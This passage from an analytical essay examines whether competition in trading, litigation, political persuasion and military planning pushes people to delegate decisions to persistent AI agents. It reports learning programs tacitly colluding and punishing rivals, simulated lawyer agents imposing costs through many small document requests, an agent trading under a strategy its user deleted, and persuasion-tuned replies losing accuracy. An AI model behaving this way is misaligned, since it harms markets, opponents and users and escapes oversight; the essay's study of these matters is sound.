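The models did better than the index in 2022 mainly because they kept about half their money out of shares. In 2020, adapting to the market hurt their returns. On average, they had 69 percent in shares at the market's peak, 14 percent at its lowest point and only 42 percent at the end of June, after most of the rebound. The trend-following rule's large gain that year partly reflects the list of 56 shares, which Wang drew from today's largest companies, but the models chose from the same list.

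Wang also separated each return into a part explained by holding the market and common types of share, and a remainder that might reflect skill. No run had a statistically significant remainder. An advantage would have to be about 14 percent a year to be detectable in a single run, so the average across runs is stronger evidence. The average remainder was −2.3 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from −4.7 to 0.1 percent.

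Backtests of language models have a further problem, because the models may have memorized what happened in the test period. Without giving it any data, Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how particular shares had moved in 2022, and its guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, four of 34 agent versions appeared to have an advantage before any correction for multiple tests, and all four had seen the companies' real names.

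The agents that Barton and colleagues studied did poorly with real money as well. Only 16 percent made a profit in the 21-day tournament, where each trade carried a 2.3 percent fee. A later group traded mostly simulated money at live prices from June to August 2026. In one week, 15 percent of these agents were ahead, compared with 53 percent of similar accounts held by ordinary traders.

These results don't show what the best trading firms can do. The agents in public contests lack the data and fast connections of a large hedge fund, and Wang tested small and mid-size models. Business Standard quotes a former hedge fund data scientist who expects that the public won't hear about such strategies working until a while after they start to.

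### Programs that learn to collude

A program that passes every test on its own can still behave differently when it interacts with another learning program. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes work by Calvano and colleagues (2020), who let pricing programs learn by trial and error in a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a rival that cut its price.

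An example shows why this can be stable. Two sellers each earn $10 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $15 that day, but the other then cuts its price for three days, during which each earns $5 a day. Undercutting therefore brings in $30 over the four days instead of $40. A program can learn this from its profits without being told to collude.

Similarly, Dou and colleagues (2025) found that simulated traders with private information about an asset learned to react less strongly to that information than they would have in a competitive market, which raised their profits and made prices less informative. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) reports that Cont and Xiong (2024) also found that learning programs that quote prices to buyers and sellers settled on wider gaps between the two prices than competition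 would produce.

A backtest cannot reveal a threat to retaliate. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes a better test, in which researchers force one program to cut its price and watch how the other responds. Testing one pair of programs may not be enough. Frick (2026) found in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that in 36 percent of simulations, programs learned punishments strong enough to make a brief price cut unprofitable. Testing one trained pair would therefore miss this behavior 64 percent of the time, while testing ten independently trained pairs would miss it only about 1 percent of the time.

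Dou and colleagues also found a form of collusion that needs no threats. Programs that learn in similar ways can make the same mistake, such as trading too cautiously, and all profit from it. A forced price cut might not reveal this, since the others may not retaliate. A firm that screens strategies for profit may favour ones that collude, so someone has to test their effect on the whole market.

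### What has to keep running

Trading supports premise 3 when the proposals are fixed lists of orders or when their scores come only from past data. But firms can screen complete strategies, and a small live trial reveals some of the market reactions that a backtest misses.

The support for premise 4 is weaker. Reacting faster than people can requires keeping something in the market, but a fixed rule can be enough. Barton and colleagues tested one on 6,400 positions that their later group of agents had taken. The rule closed each position after a 2 percent loss or a 4 percent gain, whatever the agent would have decided later. It improved results by an average of 0.39 percent per position, mostly by preventing very large losses, though the positions still lost money overall.

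Using memory more didn't clearly help those agents either. The ones that wrote to their memory more often tended to earn less, although this doesn't show that writing more caused the lower earnings. One agent took 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later.

A fixed rule will eventually stop working if rivals learn to exploit it or the market changes. A firm can respond with staged review, retraining the program and testing it before using it again. This becomes impractical if the program has to change faster than the firm can test it. A rival that let its program retrain itself every minute might then have an advantage, but it would be relying on limits and a stop switch to protect it from a program that nobody had tested in its current form.

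## Litigation and campaigns

A trading firm whose rivals react within microseconds has to let a program place each order, but a company in a lawsuit usually has weeks to answer each move by the other side. Election campaigns last months and military campaigns can last years, and both divide into stages at which people can stop and change the plan. In contests this slow, adapting may require only a review at the right moments.

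### From complaint to judgment

Suppose a customer sues the company in a US federal court, claiming that a faulty machine part caused a factory fire. Discovery follows the opening papers, and each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other question its witnesses under oath. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, by arguing that no important fact is in dispute. The sides can settle at any point. The table gives the standard time limits, which judges often change.

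| Stage | What the company learns | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The claims and usually the kind of damages sought | 21 days to answer or ask the court to dismiss the case |
| Discovery | What the documents contain and what witnesses will say | 30 days for each set of written requests |
| Expert reports | How the other side explains the fire and values the damage | 30 days for a report in rebuttal |
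| Summary judgment | Which evidence the other side relies on most | Usually a few weeks |
| Settlement talks | What the other side might accept | 14 days to accept a formal offer of judgment, otherwise no fixed limit |
| Trial | Testimony and the judge's rulings | Seconds in the courtroom, or overnight between sessions |
| Judgment | The result | 30 days to appeal |

The company therefore has 30 days to answer the new expert report with one of its own. If it takes two days to generate ten replies and have a lawyer compare them, the company could do this 15 times before the deadline.

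Legal ethics rules already require a person to approve the most important decision, whether to settle. Under the model rule in the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), a lawyer must follow the client's decision on settlement but only has to consult the client about how to pursue the case. The official comment in Massachusetts's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 1.2* likewise requires the client to decide whether to settle a civil case.

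A client can give a lawyer some authority in advance. Under the bar association's comment on the model rule, the lawyer can rely on that authority unless circumstances change materially, and the client can withdraw it at any time. The company could give an AI negotiator authority on the same terms.

### A settlement figure that changes

Suppose the award will be $4 million if the company loses. Neither side knows whether a laboratory test of the failed part will show a defect, and the chances are even. The company has a 70 percent chance of losing at trial if the test shows a defect and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. Completing discovery, including the test, costs each side $200,000, and a trial costs each side another $300,000.

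Before the test, the company's chance of losing is 45 percent, so the expected award is $1.8 million. Its own costs would add $500,000, so it should pay up to $2.3 million to settle. The other side would have the same costs, so it should accept anything above $1.3 million. The table shows, in millions of dollars, how the figures change if the two sides always settle halfway between their limits.

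| | Before the test | Test shows no defect | Test shows a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected award at trial | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Most the company should pay to avoid trial | 2.3 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Least the other side should accept | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Settlement | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 |

If the company left an offer of $1.8 million open after the test, the other side would accept it if there was no defect and refuse it if there was one. The company would pay $1.8 million in the first case and an average of $3.1 million, including trial costs, in the second, for an overall average of $2.45 million. The company can instead write a rule before the test that offers $0.8 million or $2.8 million depending on the result, which would cost $1.8 million on average.

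Waiting for the test is still a mistake in this example, because the average settlement is $1.8 million either way and settling first saves each side $200,000. Information that both sides receive can change the right settlement figure without being worth the wait.

A more general rule also covers reports that nobody expected. The company should pay up to

$$pD+c,$$

where $p$ is its chance of losing, $D$ is the likely award and $c$ is the remaining cost of going to trial. If the test shows a defect and a new report then raises $D$ to $6 million, the limit rises to $4.5 million. The company can adopt this formula on the first day, but someone has to read the report to decide whether a court would believe it.

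### Lawyers and judges in simulation

A good simulation of the rest of the case would let the company score complete litigation strategies before using them. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) uses a simulation to search for procedural tactics. Two agents choose among 13 kinds of move, such as requesting documents, filing a motion or offering to settle. Software applies the rules and adds up the costs, and a simulated judge grants motions and penalizes abuse with set probabilities.

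Badhe compared four kinds of agent, counting a settlement as half a win. A neural network trained by trial and error won 74 percent of its games. An agent that chose a general tactic, such as delay, and had GPT-4o pick a matching move won 57 percent. GPT-4o alone won 43 percent, and a simple handwritten rule won 25 percent. The network had trained for 300 games and then stayed frozen, so a strategy fixed in advance came first. But it had trained only against the handwritten rule, and that was the only opponent it had an advantage over when every agent played every other. In those games, the agent that chose a general tactic beat all three others.

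Some agents found ways to wear down an opponent without breaking a rule. In one sequence, an agent kept making moderate document requests, with settlement offers in between. Each request was small enough to avoid a penalty, but together they imposed heavy costs. A lawyer who approved the requests one at a time might miss their combined effect. Such pressure didn't reliably win cases, since GPT-4o and the handwritten rule used it most and won least often.

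The reported averages don't support Badhe's claim that stricter penalties reduced the behaviour of exploiting procedure. The score for it was 24.6 when penalties were least likely and 25.7 when they were most likely, a difference well within the margin of error. The simulation also uses simplified rules and a judge that never learns, and Badhe has not compared its results with real cases.

In *LegalWorld*, Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026) built a more realistic simulation from 75,309 Chinese civil cases that went to appeal. A lawyer agent advises a client, drafts documents, and argues the trial and then the appeal, and a case record carries facts, evidence and positions from one stage to the next. All six models tested on 100 cases did better at drafting than in the courtroom, where a lawyer has to combine the record with what the opponent and the judge have just said. GPT-5.2, for example,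 scored 0.83 out of 1 for identifying the parties in appeal documents but 0.55 for using evidence in the appeal hearing.

This simulation could not test the company's response to a surprise report, because it leaves out expert opinions, counterclaims and failed settlement talks. It also takes the decision to appeal from the real case, so a lawyer agent would face an appeal however well it argued the trial.

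Simulated judges are not yet accurate enough to choose between similar strategies. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated judgments with real ones in 100 Chinese cases. Simulating the trial instead of judging directly from the facts raised the average score from 5.11 to 5.19 with one model as judge, and by about a third of a point with two others. On a subset of 30 cases, changing the order of the evidence lowered the score by 0.38. A company that used this judge to choose the order of its evidence might therefore pick one that works only in the simulation. The score also depended on the quality of the summaries passed from each stage to the next, and fell by 0.40 or more when a weaker model wrote them.

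*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) proposes using simulated jurors as a focus group for revising trial strategies. The jurors tended to keep their early impressions, and an emotional statement by the defendant could help or hurt. The simulation replaces testimony and cross-examination with a speech, so it can't show how a strategy would hold up under questioning. Lawyers could rehearse their answers to Supreme Court justices with the programs in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), which imitate the questions of particular justices.

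Simulated lawyers can also learn from one case to the next. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *AgentCourt*, had two lawyer agents argue 1,000 civil cases and record useful laws, tactics and precedents after each one. The underlying model stayed the same, but its score on questions about courtroom exchanges rose by 12.1 percent. Zuo and colleagues got a smaller gain of 2.3 points out of 100 in new cases by using notes on earlier cases of the same type. In both experiments the agents wrote their notes after a case ended, when a lawyer could have checked them.

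### What conversation adds to a message

Experiments on political persuasion measure the value of interaction more directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Most participants discussed a political issue with a language model that tried to change their minds, while some read a 200-word message written by a model. Everyone rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after.

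A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.94 points more than a message it wrote, a 41 percent larger effect. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52 percent. These percentages imply that a message moved opinion by about 7 points and a conversation by about 10. The ratio of the two effects, treated as an adaptivity gap, is about 1.4 to 1.5, well below the factor of three in the ten-round task.

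Some of that difference probably comes from length. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, enough for a model to write far more than 200 words. The number of factual claims also best predicted which versions of the AI persuaded people. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving it information about the person beforehand added just 0.43 points.

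Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested the role of volume more directly in a series of experiments with 18,978 conversations. They limited an AI to replies of about 55 words, sent at human speed, instead of nearly 300 words sent at once. The number of turns stayed about the same, so the AI could still respond to everything the person wrote. But it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. Separating the value of responding from the value of saying more would require testing a fixed message as long as a full conversation.

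*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between eight one-shot set-ups and four interactive ones. But it measured how persuasive AI was compared with humans, and 12 set-ups are too few to rule out a difference as large as the one in the UK experiments.

The effects fade but don't vanish quickly. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A campaign would therefore do better to hold such conversations close to election day or repeat them.

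These systems didn't need a goal that lasted beyond the conversation. The 2025 team compared eight sets of instructions, and the 2026 experiments used the winning approach of providing information. With these instructions fixed in advance, the AI beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had spent about eight hours preparing. Coaching based on the AI's methods narrowed the gap only slightly. This is good evidence that a contingent strategy screened on one group can work on another, at least when the listeners are not trying to defeat it.

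The 2025 experiments also tested stepwise screening, in which a model generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for two openly available Llama models but only about 0.6 for leading commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar. It also made the Llama models' claims slightly less accurate, as the second model selected replies only for persuasiveness.

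Campaigns want votes and donations as well as changed opinions, so it matters which outcome they measure. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the versions that changed opinions most generally did not produce the most signatures. A campaign that chose its chatbot by surveying opinions could pick one that is poor at collecting signatures.

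### Testing advertisements in batches

Campaigns already screen advertisements in parallel by showing different drafts to separate groups and spending their money on the drafts that do best. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, studied 146 such experiments from the 2018 and 2020 US elections, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), they found that it is hard to predict which advertisements will work without testing them, and that the benefit goes mainly to campaigns rich enough to run the winners widely. The testing company Swayable reports in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that it ran tests for the great majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025.

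The number of respondents limits how many drafts are worth testing. Suppose the true effects of a campaign's drafts have a standard deviation of one percentage point, and 4,000 people take part in a test. If about half of them support the candidate, the measured support in a group of $m$ people has a standard error of about $50/\sqrt{m}$ points. The expected gain from picking the top-scoring draft, compared with an average one, is then:

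| Drafts tested | People per draft | Expected gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 500 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 100 | 0.42 |

A language model can write 40 drafts almost as easily as eight, but testing all 40 on the same number of people as would have tested eight gives a worse result. A campaign would do better to discard the weakest drafts before the test, or to run a second round of testing on the leaders.

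An advertisement test measures how people respond before rivals have replied. If an opponent answers the advertisement that tested best with a damaging fact, the campaign needs to write and test new drafts. It can usually do both within days, so it needs to screen drafts in regular batches, more often near the election.

### Branches and sequels

Military planners prepare some of their responses before an operation begins. *Joint Planning*, a manual from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, treats contingency plans as "branches and sequels" to a campaign plan. A branch is an option for changing course during an operation if an expected event occurs. A sequel is a follow-on operation that depends on how the current one ends.

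Suppose an army plans to cross a river by a bridge. One branch might send it to a crossing further north if the enemy destroys the bridge. The sequels might be to pursue the enemy if the crossing succeeds, dig in after a stalemate and withdraw after a defeat. These branches and sequels make the plan a contingent strategy, though an incomplete one. Senior commanders can approve them all in advance, so the officer at the river can act without waiting for permission.

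As in the settlement talks, a plan that covered every situation would soon be too long to write, so planners usually prepare for a few that seem likely or especially dangerous. The Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke warned in the nineteenth century that no plan extends with certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force.

An enemy can also exploit the conditions attached to a branch. In 1944, the Allies used false radio traffic and double agents to suggest that the Normandy landings were a diversion and that the main invasion would come near Calais. German commanders kept strong forces around Calais for weeks after the landings. Their plan to hold a reserve for the main attack was reasonable, but they misjudged which attack that was.

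US military planning combines prepared options with repeated reviews. The Lightning Press' *Joint Operation Planning*, an extract from a guide to military doctrine, describes reviews throughout planning and execution, in which civilian and military leaders discuss the plan's assumptions and the risks they will accept. Some plans generally need review by the secretary of defense. According to the same publisher's *Joint Planning Process (JPP)*, mission analysis sometimes continues until the operation ends, and planners repeat later steps whenever new requirements arise.

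### Decisions that cannot wait for a review

Most of the important decisions in these contests can wait for a review. The company can recalculate its settlement limit after the laboratory test, a political campaign can replace an advertisement after a rival replies, and a general can often choose between branches after seeing what the enemy has done. These decisions require up-to-date information and a good record of events, but no agent has to keep running in the meantime.

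Proposals are harder to screen when people have to decide within seconds. A lawyer has to object to an improper question before the witness answers it, and can't pause a cross-examination to compare ten follow-up questions. A voter in a text conversation won't wait a day for each reply. People can still choose and test a person or AI system beforehand to do the responding. That responder has to stay in the task only during the exchange, which usually lasted about 14 minutes for the AI systems in the 2026 persuasion experiments.

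Like the choice of an opening letter, a decision to accuse the customer of fraud is hard to screen even when there is plenty of time. No one can tell from past records how the other side would react, and a later review can't undo the accusation.

An opponent can also use up the time for review by making more moves. Thirty days is long enough to answer one set of document requests carefully, but perhaps not 50 sets generated overnight by an AI system. US federal rules normally limit each side to ten witness interviews under oath and each party to 25 written questions for any other party. They set no fixed limit on document requests, so the recipient would have to ask the judge for protection or use AI to answer faster than its lawyers can check the answers.

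## Convex payoffs and the pressure to hand over decisions

If an AI system sends the company 50 sets of document requests overnight, the company must decide whether to let its own system answer before a lawyer checks each reply. The decision depends on how much a faster or better answer is worth. Under premise 1, payoffs in contests like this are convex, so near the top even a small loss of skill greatly reduces the payoff.

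### Contests with one prize

A trial or an election has one main prize, and winning by a larger margin usually earns little extra. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) analysed contests of this kind to explain executive pay, such as why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president when their skills have barely changed.

In their model, a contestant's performance is skill $\mu$ plus luck. The better performer gets a prize $W_1$ and the other gets $W_2$. If contestant $j$ faces contestant $k$, the expected prize for $j$ is

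$$W_2+(W_1-W_2)\,G(\mu_j-\mu_k),$$

where $G(d)$ is the chance that a skill lead of $d$ outweighs any difference in luck. The table assumes that each contestant's luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and it adds a contest with 99 equally skilled rivals.

| Skill lead over each rival | Chance of beating one rival | Chance of beating all 99 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 8% | Under 0.1% |
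| −1 | 24% | Under 0.1% |
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 76% | 8% |
| 2 | 92% | 32% |
| 3 | 98% | 68% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 91% |

Against one rival, payoffs are convex only for the side that is behind. Once the two sides are level, each further gain in skill raises the payoff by less. Against 99 rivals, payoffs stay convex up to a lead of about 2.5, because the luckiest of the 99 usually performs about that far above average.

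A steep pay scale doesn't prove that extra skill is worth the extra pay to the organization. Lazear and Rosen showed that, if workers don't mind risk, prizes for rank produce the same effort as paying each worker for output. A firm may choose a large prize simply because ranking its managers is easier than measuring what each one contributes.

### One performer, many customers

Sherwin Rosen described another source of convexity in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). A singer can record a song once and sell it to millions of people, so a slightly better singer can take much of the market. If the price and the number of customers both rise in proportion to quality, revenue is convex because it rises with the square of quality. Rosen also expected the price itself to rise convexly when customers have different tastes, but later theory shows that it does not have to.

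This applies more to companies that sell AI negotiators than to companies that use them. A developer can copy the best negotiator for every customer at little extra cost, but the company in the lawsuit has only one case to settle, however good its negotiator is.

### Bargains and trades

Before the laboratory test, the company should have paid at most $2.3 million to settle, and the other side should have accepted anything above $1.3 million. A perfect negotiator could therefore save the company only $500,000 compared with an even split, and skill beyond what is needed to find the other side's limit would add nothing. Payoffs can be steeper when several sellers compete for the same customer, as in the simulated freight market, because a slightly lower price can win the whole deal.

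Trading is less simple. Suppose a trader expects to earn a fraction $e$ of the value of each order before moving the price. Write $V$ for the share's daily trading volume, $q$ for the order's share of that volume and $k$ for the daily volatility. Using the square-root cost formula from Wang's tests of trading agents, the expected profit is

$$Vq\,(e-k\sqrt{q}).$$

If $V$ is $100 million, $e$ is 0.3 percent and $k$ is 2 percent, the best order is $1 million, which earns $1,000. An order of $2.25 million earns nothing, because the trader's own buying raises the price by as much as the trader expected to gain. For a given level of skill, larger positions soon stop being profitable.

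A more skilful trader can place a larger order, though. Choosing the best $q$ gives a profit of

$$\frac{4Ve^3}{27k^2},$$

so doubling the trader's edge to 0.6 percent raises the best order to $4 million and the profit to $8,000. Profits are convex in skill as long as the cost formula holds and the edge lasts.

Investment advantages tend not to last. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, found that hedge funds using AI to make investment decisions initially outperformed other hedge funds, but their lead shrank over time, even for the first adopters. The lead was about half a percentage point a month before 2017 and statistically indistinguishable from zero afterwards, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The AI funds' returns moved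 together less than those of other funds, so crowding into the same trades does not obviously explain the decline. ESMA's *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025) likewise reports that funds promoting their use of AI did not perform significantly better or worse than others.

### What a few microseconds are worth

Speed races have the most extreme payoffs. When the price of a US share index changes in Chicago, prices already on offer for related assets elsewhere are briefly out of date. Fast traders race to trade at the old prices while the firms that posted them race to cancel, and whoever sends the fastest message gets the whole gain.

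These races had been hard to measure because ordinary market records leave out the losers' failed attempts. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained about 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange from 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts. They found an average of 537 races a day for each share in the FTSE 100 index of large companies. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds.

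An average race was worth about £2, so a firm that won every race in one company's shares would have collected roughly £1,000 a day. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races were worth about £60 million a year across the UK market, and extrapolated this to about $5 billion a year for share markets worldwide. The worldwide estimate ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how they defined a race. Six firms won 82 percent of the races.

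The payoff from these races jumps at the point where a firm becomes faster than its fastest rival, and is flat on either side of it. A firm that is 20 microseconds slower than that rival earns almost nothing, and one that is a second faster earns no more than one that is 20 microseconds faster.

The jump also depends on market rules that an exchange could change. Aquilina and colleagues discuss frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short time and processes them together. If the exchange did this every tenth of a second, a lead of 10 microseconds would matter only when news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, about one time in 10,000. They estimate that removing the races would reduce what investors pay through the gap between buying and selling prices by 17 percent.

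Premise 1 is therefore too general. Payoffs are convex for the weaker side in a two-sided contest, for most entrants in a crowded one, for sellers who can serve many customers at once, and for traders whose edge is still growing. They are not convex for a side that is already ahead or for a negotiator close to the other side's limit.

### Pressure without convexity

Competition can push people towards AI agents even where payoffs aren't convex. Suppose two evenly matched sides are competing for a $1 million prize, and replacing a screened strategy with a persistent agent raises a side's skill by one unit in the table. The first side to switch raises its chance of winning from 50 to 76 percent, which is worth $260,000. Switching is worth the same to its rival, whose chance then rises from 24 to 50 percent.

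Each side will switch if it puts the cost of the agent, including the risk of losing control of it, below $260,000. After both switch, each still has a 50 percent chance of winning but bears the extra cost. A rule that stopped both from switching would leave them better off.

What matters here is how steeply the chance of winning rises when the two sides are level. In Lazear and Rosen's model with normally distributed luck, that slope is

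$$\frac{1}{2\sigma\sqrt{\pi}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each side's luck. If luck varies twice as much, one unit of skill adds about 14 percentage points instead of 26. The size of the agent's advantage matters just as much. If it adds only a tenth of a unit compared with stepwise screening, switching is worth about $28,000, which may not cover the risk.

### People as the slowest step

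Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agent AIs will have a large and growing economic advantage over tool AIs, which leave decisions to people. People are slow, and speeding up the rest of a process can't remove the time they take. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast program can make the system only twice as fast. As AI improves, people who review its decisions eventually introduce more errors than they catch.

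Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players did well by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people still contributed mainly by preparing openings before the game.

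This is a serious problem for stepwise screening, which relies on the judge to improve on the model's first choice. But chess has fixed rules and one agreed aim, so no one has to decide what counts as a good result. In a negotiation, a client who would pay more to keep the dispute private knows something about the aim that the program may not.

Delay also does no harm in some contests. When the company has 30 days to answer an expert report, an agent that finished in a minute would gain little unless it could use the remaining time to improve its answer.

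Gwern's other argument, about intelligence, is that the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can do everything a tool can by choosing to only give advice. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

That condition is hard to meet when the harm is rare. Suppose an agent saves a company $50,000 per case but has a 1 percent chance of doing something that costs it $10 million. The company loses an average of $50,000 per case, but there is a 37 percent chance that 100 cases will pass without the disaster that would reveal the problem. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

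Much of the agency Gwern describes is also internal to a model or its training. A system may learn better by choosing which examples to study, which parts of an input to focus on and how long to compute. A model trained this way can still write 100 drafts and stop. The intelligence argument is a good reason to expect developers to use such methods, but it doesn't show that the resulting model has to run the lawsuit.

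### Fast moves within an approved plan

Drexler accepts the argument about speed for tactical decisions, meaning quick choices about how to act within a plan. He expects competition to put AI in direct control of missile guidance and financial trading, for example. Strategic decisions, about which plan to follow and for what purpose, have higher stakes, less urgency and less clear criteria. He argues that people have little reason to give these up.

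The argument has three main premises. First, an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people can benefit from its ability and still make the choice themselves. Second, a strategy that people choose slowly can include very fast responses. US nuclear strategy includes such responses, and planners have revised it over decades. Third, surprises that require an immediate, large and unplanned change of strategy should be rare, especially for leaders who have had excellent advice. If one does occur, Drexler thinks a leader could scan a list of good options and choose quickly.

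Suppose an accurate scorer ranks 1,000 plans whose quality follows a bell curve, and a leader makes the final choice from the top ten. The best plan would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. A leader who picked at random from the ten would get a plan about 2.6 above average, and so would keep about four-fifths of the gain. A leader who knew anything useful that the scorer didn't could do better.

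But in a close contest, the missing fifth can matter a lot. If one unit of plan quality counts as much as one unit of skill in the table, and a rival always takes its top-ranked plan, the leader who picks at random wins only about a third of the time. Steep payoffs therefore weaken Drexler's case when leaders add nothing to the choice.

Leaders may also find it hard to tell whether they are really choosing, because whoever or whatever narrows 1,000 options to ten has already made most of the decision. Drexler answers that developers can build advisers that report costs, benefits and risks without promoting any one option, though he concedes that competition may favour systems with misleadingly attractive messages.

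Tactics are also hard to separate from strategy. A lawyer who approves only "request relevant documents" leaves a program free to wear down the other side with many moderate requests, as agents did in the *LegalSim* simulation. Approving limits on the whole series, such as a maximum number of requests, can address this, but people have to foresee which totals matter.

Drexler expects senior leaders to keep their authority because giving it up would bring growing risks for shrinking benefits. Competition could still remove them if firms that kept human leaders lost business to firms that didn't. His argument depends on the benefits being small at the strategic level, which is a claim about how much long-term planning can achieve.

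### An AI chief executive or an AI adviser

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman compare a firm whose human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers with a firm run entirely by AI. They argue that the second firm would have little or no advantage, because AI's strengths matter most in work that people can evaluate soon after it is done.

Their "short-term" AI covers more than tool AI, since it includes systems that drive cars or carry out trades, but not one that plans a company's strategy for the next decade. They say people would lose control only if AI with long-term goals were so much better in several important fields that anyone without it was at a severe disadvantage.

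They doubt this mainly because the distant future is hard for anyone to predict. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every month. A planner whose initial error is ten times smaller than a rival's can forecast only $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, months further ahead, and one whose error is 100 times smaller gains 6.6 months. Each tenfold reduction in error through better information or analysis adds only another 3.3 months, so an elaborate ten-year plan would soon be no better than a simple rule.

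Barak and Edelman also cite scores from Swedish army entrance examinations. Men who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with about 1.2 for doctors, although the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman would expect chief executives to come from the top 0.1 percent if fast and accurate reasoning were the key to running a company.

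The scores are weak evidence about AI because they compare people within a narrow range of ability, and an AI executive could have other advantages, such as reading every report in the company each morning. One reader of the essay objected that an AI system needs only one long-term strategy that works, so the case against such strategies has to cover all of them. Another pointed out that scientists and engineers often pursue long programmes, while many executives concentrate on the next quarter.

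Unpredictability makes long plans less valuable but adapting more valuable. An AI executive could replan every hour, as a heating controller does, instead of relying on a ten-year plan. Noticing changes 3.3 months before a rival might be enough to beat it. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore stronger against elaborate plans than against persistent agents. A human executive could also replan often with AI advice, so the all-AI firm's advantage depends on how much the human-led firm loses while its executive considers each change.

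They also assume that AI trained on short tasks will usually have short-term aims, which Christiano disputed in his reply.

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models what happens when every firm in a market hands its strategy to an AI agent. Each agent chooses from many business models, predicts their results and learns only from those it tries. For example, an agent might predict that selling a product will earn $5 million a year and renting it out will earn $4 million, when renting would actually earn $8 million. It sells the product, earns the $5 million it predicted and never learns that renting would have earned more.

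In the model, agents' predictions about what they actually do become nearly perfect and profits can stay high, but experiments become rare long before the catalogue runs out. A manager can restart the search by adding a new kind of business to the catalogue, but has little reason to do so if profits are already good. Adding options gives people a useful role at the strategic level, though the model assumes that people can think of options outside the catalogue and that the agents can't.

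### What organizations have delegated

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* also reports that its authors knew of no AI system in use as a complete strategist. Companies were using AI for parts of the job, such as proposing options or forecasting demand.

Investment funds went further in 2026, but most of those that described their methods left final decisions to people. According to Hedgeweek's *AI powered hedge fund startups seek edge over industry giants*, the new funds used AI agents to screen companies and recommend investments, while human managers made the decisions. Hedgeweek's *Lumenai plans launch of fully agentic AI hedge fund* describes a fund, with no performance record, whose agents would make decisions within set limits. Its human managers would keep ultimate oversight and responsibility.

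The Insider's *Бывшие управляющие Capital Group и Goldman Sachs запускают хедж-фонд*, a November 2026 article citing Bloomberg, gives more detail about a fund from the California firm Poesis. AI agents choose 80 to 100 large US stocks and decide when to buy and sell them. The founders' team sets limits and approves the trades. The fund expects to hold each stock for about three years, so it would replace roughly 30 a year and make about five trades a month. Approving so few trades takes little time and is unlikely to cost the fund much. Poesis had also let agents run two strategies without approval for a week, and the agents stayed within their mandates.

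Professional traders were cautious too, though they have an obvious interest in keeping their jobs. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), they expected the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while.

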